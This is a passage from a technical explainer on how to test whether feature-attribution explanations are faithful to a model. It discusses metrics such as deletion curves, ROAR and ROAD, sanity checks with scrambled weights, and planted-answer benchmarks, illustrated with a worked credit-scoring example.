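The first ranking does best on both curves, as it should. The next two have the same area under the deletion curve, although one of them places the unused late fee above the missed payment. This is because removing card use also removes the extra 30 points for the combination, so removing the missed payment afterwards lowers the score by only another 10. The two rankings have different areas under the insertion curve. Neither curve depends on the size of the attributions, so 35, 25 and 0 would get the same result as 99, 1 and 0.

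Removing pixels from a photograph requires choosing what to replace them with. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion but started from a blurred image for insertion. Pixels restored to a plain background can form misleading shapes. An oval patch, for example, might be classified as a balloon. Blurring does not work well for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but the choice also gave every method a higher insertion score, so scores from studies that removed pixels differently should not be compared.

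The two curves also favor different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts at the real image, while insertion starts far from it. Sharp maps tend to do well on deletion, and spread-out maps on insertion, because they restore secondary evidence sooner. The paper prefers deletion because it tests the model closer to the real image. Its own method did best on deletion and RISE did best on insertion, so each paper's method leads on a measure that happens to suit its design.

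### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many explanations only name a few features, as a lender does when it lists reasons for a refusal. For these, DeYoung and colleagues introduced a pair of metrics in 2020, originally for models that classify text. If R is the set of named features, then

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the score fell a long way without the named features. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that those features alone nearly reproduce the score. The name is confusing, since a better explanation has less "sufficiency". For the applicant, again with 0 as the removed value:

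| Named features | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Card use | 50 | 40 |
| Missed payment | 40 | 50 |
| Card use and missed payment | 60 | 0 |
| All three | 60 | 0 |

Adding the late fee to the list of reasons does not lower the result on either metric, so a lender could pad its list and score just as well. Comparisons are only fair between lists of the same length.

The two metrics test the two meanings of "you were refused because of a recent missed payment" from the first section. Comprehensiveness tests whether the refusal depended on the missed payment, and sufficiency tests whether the missed payment was enough for a refusal. For some models, one can be true and the other false. In the capped score min(x₁ + x₂, 1), an applicant with both warning signs scores 1. An explanation that names only x₁ has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because x₁ alone still gives a score of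 1. It also has the worst possible comprehensiveness, because removing x₁ changes nothing when x₂ is present. Averaging the two metrics would hide this difference.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

A list of SHAP values makes a more detailed claim than a ranking, and two metrics test the numbers themselves. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the attributions as a forecast of how far the score will fall. If I lists how much the test subtracts from each feature and φ lists the attributions, then

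infidelity = average over I of [ φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

The term φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. A lower score is better, and a score of 0 means every forecast was exact.

The result depends on I, the changes the test makes. Suppose the test sets one of the applicant's three features to 0 at a time, each equally often. The single-feature effects, 50, 40 and 0, then have an infidelity of 0, while the SHAP values for the all-zero reference, 35, 25 and 0, have an infidelity of (15² + 15² + 0²)/3 = 150. If the test instead sets all three features to 0 together, the output falls by 60. The SHAP values add up to 60, so their infidelity is 0, while the single-feature effects add up to 90, so theirs is (90 − 60)² = 900. Both sets of numbers describe the model accurately, even though each has a nonzero infidelity under one of the tests.

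Faithfulness correlation asks for less. Bhatt and colleagues proposed it in 2020:

faithfulness correlation = correlation, over random sets S of a fixed size, between f(x) − f(x with S removed) and the sum of the attributions in S

A correlation does not depend on scale, so it stays the same if every attribution is doubled. It also stays the same if a constant is added to every attribution. An explanation can therefore get a perfect 1 while assigning a nonzero attribution to a feature that has no effect.

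### PGI and PGU

For tables, the usual pair is the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant ones (PGU). Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, included both in a public benchmark of explanation methods, with several credit datasets among its test cases. Instead of removing a feature, the test adds random noise to it:

PGI(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| when x′ has noise in the k top-ranked features

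PGU(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| when x′ has noise in all the other features

A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. The benchmark summarizes the results for different values of k as the area under a curve.

Gaussian noise makes little sense for yes-or-no features, so suppose the test for the credit model flips each chosen feature with a probability of one half. An explanation that puts card use first has a PGI(1) of 25, because the score falls by 50 half the time. Its PGU(1) is 20, from flipping the missed payment. If the explanation puts the late fee first, PGI(1) is 0 and PGU(1) is 37.5. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) notes that PGI depends only on the order of the features, a limitation that deletion shares. PGI also uses the absolute change in the score, so getting every sign wrong would not lower an explanation's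 PGI.

PGI also depends on the amount of noise. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and never uses x₂. The input to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 2. An explanation that ranks x₁ first is better than one that ranks x₂ first, but PGI does not show this clearly. Noise in x₂ never changes the output, and noise in x₁ changes it only if it pushes x₁ below 0. That happens about three times in 100,000 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two explanations score almost the same, compared with about 16% of the time when the standard deviation is 2. To choose the noise level well, the analyst would have to know how far away the decision boundary is in the direction that matters, which is close to knowing the right explanation already.

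### The removal rule can decide the winner

Every metric so far needs a feature removal rule, as SHAP does, and the choice can change which explanation passes. One rule sets a feature to 0. Another redraws it from real applicants who match this one on the other features. Removing one feature at a time lowers the refused applicant's score by these amounts:

| Removal rule | Card use (A) | Missed payment (B) | Late fee (C) |
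|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Redraw from matching applicants | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the applicants with a missed payment and a late fee have low card use, so redrawing card use lowers the score to 20 half of the time, for an average fall of 25. But redrawing the missed payment changes nothing, as with conditional permutation, so a feature the model uses looks as irrelevant as one it doesn't use.

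Now suppose that an analyst uses these falls to test two sets of SHAP values for the applicant. The faithfulness correlations, with one feature removed at a time, are:

| Explanation | Values for A, B, C | Test sets features to 0 | Test redraws features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP with the all-zero reference | 35, 25, 0 | 0.996 | 0.721 |
| SHAP with the conditional rule | 22.5, 7.5, 7.5 | 0.655 | 1.000 |

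On each test, the explanation that uses the same removal rule scores best. The conditional values get a perfect result even though they give the late fee 7.5 points, because a perfect correlation only requires the missed payment and the fee to have equal values. A developer who picks the explanation method and the test together can easily get a good result without noticing that the two were bound to agree.

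Setting features to 0 creates inputs unlike the model's training data, so the score might fall because the altered input is unusual rather than because the feature mattered. This problem is severe with photographs, and researchers have tried to fix it by retraining the model, making the removal harder to detect, and preparing the model for missing inputs.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary test images to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. But a new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because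 it had not been trained on images like these.

Hooker and colleagues' solution, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network does badly, the explanation had found pixels that carried information. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, which required creating 540 altered datasets and training five networks on each.

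Three well-known methods did no better than random rankings and often did worse: gradients, Integrated Gradients, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals. SmoothGrad's averaging didn't help. Two similar methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

ROAR takes extra computing time, and it measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one that the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network. They also acknowledge that if accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless or other pixels may have carried the same information.

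Hooker and colleagues' own check of ROAR shows how much retraining the model can affect the result. They made artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the outcome, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy quickly as those 12 were removed. With ROAR, which retrains the model, it lost none until all 12 were gone, and Hooker and colleagues took this as proof that retraining gives the right answer. But all 16 features also contained a shared noise signal, and a least-squares model uses the 12 to subtract that noise from the other 4. The original model therefore did rely on the 12, so ROAR gave the wrong answer about what that model used, although it correctly showed which features carried information about the outcome.

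### Less conspicuous removal

Retraining also lets information leak through the shape or position of the removed area. Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the blank patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation fails the test.

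Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leak is large in practice. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, but gave it only the positions of the pixels an explanation had selected, not their colours. With one explanation method, the network still reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for full images.

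Their method, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise:

new pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

If a neighbour is missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The altered images look enough like real ones that ROAD skips the retraining. Rong and colleagues compared eight explanation methods and measured how well different versions of the test agreed on their order, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none:

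| Rankings compared | Average colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Important pixels first or last, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Important pixels first or last, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, important pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, important pixels last | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. The new filling also reversed some rankings. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad was last when the test replaced the most important pixels with the average colour and retrained. With ROAD's filling, SmoothGrad was first, and the squared and variance versions, the type that had done so well on ROAR, came third and fourth. This comparison used a different set of photographs from ImageNet, so it does not overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that the replacement colour contributed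 to that result.

Two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD share a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. ROAD also fills in removed pixels by assuming that they resemble their neighbours, and the columns of a loan table have no neighbours in that sense.

### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, took a middle course. They continue training a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, so that gaps no longer confuse it. The gaps don't depend on any explanation, so their shape cannot leak the answer, and one copy serves for every method under test. The test then removes a random selection of the features that the explanation ranks highest, and never more than the copy met in training:

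number removed = the smaller of α × s and β × d

Here s is the number of features in the explanation, d is the number in the whole input, α is the intended share of the explanation to remove, and β is the largest share of features missing from any input used to train the copy. With 1,000 pixels, an explanation of 400, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the test removes 100 pixels instead of 200.

To find out whether this works, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they already knew. They took a heat map from an established method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it with noise. A sound metric should rank the six versions by how little noise they contain. The table shows how well each metric did when it removed the most important pixels. The signs here run so that 1 is the correct order and −1 is exactly backwards:

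| Metric | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly reverse order, with the noisiest at the top. F-Fidelity did much better but still made mistakes. When the older metrics kept the important pixels and removed the rest, however, all four ranked the image versions correctly. Ordinary removal also worked without correction for a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The experiment compares only better and worse copies of one map, so a metric could pass it and still rank two different methods wrongly.

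### What the repairs do to the missed payment

Each of these repairs could hide the missed payment's effect in the lender's test. As with drop-and-retrain importance, a retrained model would use the late fee instead. ROAD's idea, applied to a table, would fill in the removed value from related features, and the late fee shows that this value must be 1. No real applicant has a late fee without a missed payment, so a fine-tuned copy can learn that this combination means the missed payment was masked. It can then go back to predicting 70.

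*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes a method, AXE, that does not alter the inputs. AXE checks whether a simple nearest-neighbour model can reproduce the predictions from the features that an explanation ranks highest. In the lender's records, card use and the late fee are enough to reproduce every score, so AXE could not detect the error if an explanation named the fee instead of the missed payment.

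The repairs therefore make a test true to the data but less true to the model. That is reasonable for a photograph with grey squares in it, because nobody will submit one to the classifier. It is a mistake for the refused applicant, whose altered record could occur in practice. If the bank corrects a wrongly recorded missed payment but forgets to cancel the fee, its model will have to score a person with a fee and a clean record, and the original formula gives that person a score of 30.

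### Metrics that disagree

Doubts about these metrics go back some years. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before they ask what it measures. They tested two metrics for heat maps on a CIFAR-10 classifier. One was the average fall in the score during deletion, known as AOPC, with either the most or the least important pixels removed first. The other was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone. They asked whether

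- different images led to the same ranking of explanation methods,
- an image that was hard for one method was also hard for the others,
- different metrics gave similar results for the same heat maps.

Tomsett and colleagues measured how well the rankings agreed across images with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. They found that the metrics could be unreliable for individual heat maps and did not measure the same thing. Even the choice between replacing a pixel with the average colour and replacing it with a random one significantly affected the results. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adapted two of these checks for other metrics. It repeats that a metric has to be consistent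 to be valid, but that a consistent metric can still measure the wrong thing.

In 2026, Shanklin and colleagues showed that metrics can conflict even when each one works perfectly. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and a score of 20. Setting a single feature to 0 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compared three sets of attributions on infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using the top two features for the last two:

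| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different explanation first because the features interact. Features 3 and 4 have the smallest effects by themselves, but removing both takes away 19 of the 20 points. Infidelity, as set up here, altered one feature at a time, so it could not detect this interaction. None of the disagreement comes from sampling noise, and the model isn't especially odd, since switching a feature on never lowers its score.

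Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form and trace their differences to three choices:

| Choice | What the designer decides | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Which altered inputs to run | Comprehensiveness removes one set of features, while AOPC removes a growing series of sets |
| Scoring | Which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour | A large change counts for the explanation in PGI and against it in PGU |
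| Aggregation | How to combine the results into one number | Infidelity takes an average, while faithfulness correlation takes a correlation |

They conclude that the word "faithful" leaves these choices open. An explanation must describe the model accurately, but it is unclear what a bare list of features claims about the model, so further measurement can't identify one correct metric. Someone has to justify the choices for a particular use. They try this approach on the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

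This framework explains the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency well, along with the two infidelity results in the credit model, but it does not explain every disagreement. ROAR ranked a Grad-CAM map below copies of it that were mostly noise. That ranking can't be defended as a test of some other reasonable claim, because random noise contains no claim about the network worth testing. The framework also covers only metrics that leave the model unchanged, which excludes ROAR because it retrains the model. An analyst with two conflicting results should check that both metrics can reject noise before asking which claim each one tests.

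### Reading a pass or a failure

A validator can't interpret a large fall in the score without knowing how much the score would fall with a meaningless explanation. On ImageNet, removing random pixels cut accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. The same fall after removing the pixels that an explanation had marked would show only that the network can't cope with damaged pictures. OpenXAI therefore includes random attributions alongside the real methods, and a validator should ask for the same control, with the same number of features removed in the same way.

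Comparing an explanation with one random ranking isn't enough, because that ranking may score well by chance. For the refused applicant, the ranking that puts the late fee second has a deletion area of 26.7, which is better than the random average of 33.3, but three of the six possible rankings do at least that well. The validator should draw many random rankings, perhaps 1,000 for a model with 30 features, and report how often they match or beat the explanation.

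Both Hooker and colleagues and Tomsett and colleagues added a control that is harder to beat, an edge detector, whose output depends on the image but not on the network. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation failed to beat the edge detector. A lender's equivalent control could be a ranking of features by how strongly they are associated with past defaults. In the small example, this ranking would put card use first and leave the missed payment and the late fee tied. An explanation that did no better than this ranking might describe the lender's customers rather than its model.

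If an explanation clearly beats both controls, the validator may conclude that altering the features it identifies, in the way the test altered them, moves this model's score more than altering other features does. This evidence is useful but narrow. Deletion and PGI don't test whether the sizes of the attributions are right. An explanation may also pass almost automatically when the test uses the explanation's own removal rule, so the validator should repeat the test under another rule. Most published results are averages over many cases, but a refused applicant receives only one explanation, and Tomsett and colleagues stress that a method with a good average can still produce a bad explanation for one image.

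Results from other datasets are not much help either. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 datasets. Explanation quality did not reliably follow model accuracy, and seemed to depend more on the complexity of the data and how the features were distributed. Some of the tests were also a poor fit for tabular data. The software they used implemented one metric only for images, so they had to present each row to it as an image. They had also split each categorical feature into several yes-or-no columns, and changing such columns one at a time can produce a row that describes a person with two marital statuses or none.

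A failure is harder to interpret than a pass, because the explanation is only one of the things that may be wrong. The noise may have been too small to reach the decision boundary. Two features may be redundant, as in the capped score, so that removing either one alone changes nothing. The test may have replaced the missed payment with values drawn from people who had all missed one too. Or the model may have given an arbitrary score to a case unlike any in its training data. The validator can tell most of these causes apart by looking at the altered cases. For the refused applicant, this takes four runs of the model. The score is 20 without card use, 30 without the missed payment, 70 without the fee, and 10 without both card use and the missed payment. These scores show what the refusal depended on more clearly than any of the metrics do. With 30 features, nobody can run every combination,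 but the validator can usually run the few that an explanation makes claims about.

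## Testing explanation methods where the answer is known

Tests that alter a model's inputs are hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance what the right explanation is. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing an explanation method on a model they understand. They can scramble a network's weights, which destroys what it learned, or build a model that uses each feature in a known way.

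### Scrambled weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from a modest requirement: if the network changes, its explanation should change too. Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute a heat map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue down through the layers until the whole network is random.
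4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Another version of the test randomises one layer at a time. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network cannot have learned what a handwritten 3 looks like, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, barely changed even when every weight was random. A developer could not use such a map to find a fault in the trained network, because a network without the fault would produce nearly the same map.

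The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. A bird's outline stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when they ranked pixels by signed value, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value or its distance from a reference, so the photograph remains visible in the map whatever the slopes are. A person looking at the map could easily mistake the outline for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

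The same test works on tabular data. A program that ranks features by their association with past defaults would fail, because it would return the same list for any credit model. Conditional SHAP would pass when the model is fully scrambled, because scrambling changes the applicants' scores. But it gives the credit model and its twin the same values, so it doesn't respond to the smaller change of using the late fee instead of the missed payment. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a method responds to every change in a model.

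### When an unchanged map is correct

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images can determine the result. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and the correct map for the trained network also highlights the digit. The two maps then match even if the explanation method works correctly.

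Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random one. In one task, they paired a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from another group, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name only the member of the first group. Maps for a random network highlighted both halves of the picture, but for the trained network, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation also passed when the task was to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. They conclude that the revised test may be too weak to separate the methods.

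Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. One of the measures was the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

(2 × covariance of maps A and B + c) / (variance of A + variance of B + c)

where c is a small constant. The covariance is high when the bright areas of the two maps coincide. If a method returns pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is close to its minimum, so the noise passes easily. This favours the plain gradient, whose maps for deep networks resemble noise. In a test that covered parts of the image, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Such tests have their own weaknesses, but the reversal is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

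Binder and colleagues also object to the order in which the layers are scrambled. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers can't use it, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should not highlight the lake before or after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should change little.

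This second objection is weak when every layer is random, the case where guided backpropagation failed most strikingly, but it matters more when only some layers are scrambled. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports results for networks scrambled from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time. Most correlations with the original map were between −0.18 and 0.30, but scrambling one particular layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. Either the method was insensitive to that layer or the layer had little effect on the output. Researchers can tell which by measuring how much the output changed as well as how much the map changed.

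### Models with a planted answer

Scrambling a model can show that an explanation doesn't depend on it, but not that the explanation is right. To test whether it is right, researchers need to know how the model uses each feature. In one version of this test, which Nauta and colleagues call the white box check, they train a readable model, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, run the explanation method on it as if it were unreadable, and compare the explanation with how the model actually makes its predictions.

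Garreau and von Luxburg ran a check of this kind on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, and LIME found the right features but did not measure their effects correctly. Even when a model is readable, as Marques-Silva and Huang's small tree is, people can still disagree about what its Shapley values should measure.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where programmers write many small "unit tests" that each check one behaviour. They built neural networks by hand, setting the weights themselves, so that each network showed one behaviour that might confuse an explanation method. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error between each method's attributions and the planted answer for four of the hand-built networks:

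| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature sets another's weight | A value of zero matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |

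Some of these failures have a clear cause. Gradient × input multiplies by the feature's value, so it gives no credit to a feature whose value is zero, even a heart rate of zero, which would be the most important fact in a patient's record. In the cancellation network, the conflict between the two features pushes the internal slopes to zero, so the gradient methods credit neither feature. Similar cancellation can occur in medicine when a patient with a fever has a normal temperature because they have just taken a drug that lowers it.

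The gap between 0.470 and 0.055 is more likely to come from KernelSHAP sampling too few combinations of features than from its linear surrogate, to which Lee and colleagues attribute its errors. KernelSHAP and the sampled Shapley values estimate the same quantity, and KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values even for a non-linear model when it uses all the combinations.

The benchmark also exposed a bug in Captum, a popular explanation library. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get zero attribution. DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference back through the layers, had an error of 62.9 on this network when run with Captum, which applied a correction at the wrong stage. When Lee and colleagues applied it at the right stage, the error fell to 0. A bug like this would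 be very hard to spot in explanations of a real credit model.

### The answer key contains choices too

The near-perfect scores in the third column of the table depend on how Lee and colleagues calculated the correct attributions. In that network, a yes-or-no feature determines the weight of a continuous one. For instance, salary might count for more in the credit scores of older applicants. They set the continuous feature to zero first and the yes-or-no feature second. Once the continuous feature is zero, its weight makes no difference, so the yes-or-no feature always gets an attribution of zero.

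For the refused applicant, the same procedure, with card use removed first, gives 50 to card use (70 − 20) and 10 to the missed payment (20 − 10). Exact SHAP values with the same all-zero reference are 35, 25 and 0. They would have a mean squared error of (15² + 15² + 0²)/3 = 150 against this answer key, even though they contain no mistake. Removing the features in the opposite order would give 20 to card use and 40 to the missed payment. An answer key for a model with interactions is therefore an attribution method too, and methods that make the same choices score better against it.

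When the model is a simple weighted sum, there is much less choice in how to assign contributions to the features. Once the reference is fixed, each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the reference value. An error here would be a fault in the method, but all the methods in the table got it right.

### Two simulations by central-bank staff

Many benchmarks plant the answer in the data instead of the model. In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino reported one such simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated tables with 50,000 rows and 50 features, and made the outcome a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network to each table. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and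 permutation importance, and compared each ranking with the order of the true weights. They repeated this 500 times.

When the features were independent, the rank correlation with the true order was close to 1 for every method. When the features were correlated, the median rank correlation was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and it was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

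Cickovic and Serafino attribute this to mild correlation, because the median absolute correlation between pairs of features was about 0.20. But a minority of pairs were much more strongly correlated, and these may have caused much of the damage.

A bigger problem is that these benchmarks judge explanations against the weights that generated the data. Those weights describe how the outcome arose, but a fitted model may have found another way to predict it. Suppose a simulation generates outcomes from the credit formula and training happens to produce its twin. The benchmark would count the missed payment as important and the late fee as irrelevant, so it would penalize an explanation that described the twin correctly. Checking the model's accuracy first, as Nauta and colleagues recommend for planted data, would not help, because the twin predicts perfectly.

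The low scores therefore combine errors in how the explanations describe the models with mismatches between the models and the formula behind the data. The linear regression could help to separate the two. With 50,000 rows, it should recover the true weights closely unless some features are nearly identical, so a poor ranking for that model would point to the explanation method or to differences in the features' scales. A poor ranking for a random forest could come from the forest itself, as in Hooker and Mentch's simulations. The results are still a strong reason for caution when using these rankings to learn what drives defaults, but they are weaker evidence about whether the methods describe the models correctly.

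Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, a Bank of Spain working paper, used a different known answer, a ranking of features by importance. They created 250 artificial credit datasets with 45 to 100 features each, in which 3% to 7% of borrowers defaulted. For each feature, they set four proportions: how much its values for defaulters and non-defaulters overlapped, how much noise to add, how many values to move to the wrong borrowers and how many to delete. They added up the four proportions and ranked the features with the lowest totals as most important.

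They compared the true ranking with those from SHAP and permutation importance, using a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list:

rank-based overlap = (1 − ρ) × sum over depths d of ρᵈ⁻¹ × (share of the top d features that both lists contain)

With ρ = 0.925, the top ten features carry about three quarters of the weight. With ρ = 0.99, the weight is spread over much more of the list. The average results were:

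| Model | ρ | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.99 | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| Boosted trees | 0.925 | 0.663 | 0.564 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| Neural network | 0.925 | 0.558 | 0.555 |

SHAP's lead was statistically significant for the boosted trees but not for the neural network. Alonso and Carbó call the scores for boosted trees remarkably high, but this measure needs a random baseline as much as a deletion test does. Two random rankings of 71 features, the average number in these datasets, would score about 0.19 with ρ = 0.925, so the methods clearly found real information. With ρ = 0.99, random rankings could score as much as 0.72, depending on how the software treats the end of the list, which makes a score of 0.84 much less impressive.

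The correlations in these datasets stayed between -0.1 and 0.1, so the study covers the easy case in the Bank of England simulation. SHAP still often misplaced important features, and in one dataset it ranked the second and third most important features 10th and 15th. Correlation is therefore not the only reason a ranking can miss the planted answer. The boosted trees also predicted defaults better than the neural network did, and Alonso and Carbó suggest that this may be why the trees' explanations scored higher. If so, the benchmark scores partly reflected how well the models predicted.

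Adding up the four proportions is also a questionable way to rank features. A feature whose values overlap completely is useless to a lender even if its data are clean, but it could have a lower total than a noisy feature that carries some information. Alonso and Carbó limited the overlap to 90%, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (2022), a policy brief by the same economists, describes a dataset with correlations of 0.4 among the ten most important features. SHAP ranked the second and third most important features 3rd and 8th in that dataset, but one example is not enough to determine how much correlation matters.

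### A feature that helps without predicting anything

Even with a known model and known data, people can disagree about which features deserve credit. Suppose that an applicant's card balance is the sum of personal spending, which affects default, and work expenses, which an employer pays back and which have no relation to default:

x₁ = signal + noise (card balance)

x₂ = noise (work expenses)

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers personal spending exactly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, because it removes unwanted variation from another feature. Suppose that the signal and the noise are independent, follow bell curves, and each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The table includes SHAP values for an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 2, whose high balance consists entirely of work expenses:

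| Calculation | Card balance | Work expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.71 | 0 |
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Error added by dropping the feature and retraining | 1 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value, marginal rule | 2 | −2 |
| SHAP value, conditional rule | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Every calculation except the correlation gives credit to work expenses. Even the conditional rule, which is supposed to be true to the data, does so, because knowing the expenses changes what a high balance implies.

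Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that an explanation should not mark a suppressor as important, since it has no statistical association with the outcome. Their concern is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know what predicts default, because a reader who sees −2 for work expenses may wrongly conclude that people with high expenses default less often. But an auditor who followed this advice would miss a feature the model uses. If the bank mistakenly recorded the applicant's work expenses as 0, the score would rise from 0 to 2.

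An answer key based on the weights that generated the outcome, like the Bank of England's, would rank work expenses equal to the card balance. A key based on the overlap between defaulters and non-defaulters, like the Bank of Spain's, would rank them last, because the two groups' work expenses overlap completely. A faithful explanation would therefore pass one test and fail the other. Before using a benchmark score, an analyst needs to find out whether the key describes a model or a dataset.

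### From planted answers to real models

An analyst usually learns more from a clear failure on a simple model than from a pass. If a method cannot detect that a short formula doesn't use the late fee, nobody should trust it to detect this in an ensemble of 500 trees. A pass shows only that the method, with those settings, can detect that behaviour in that kind of model.

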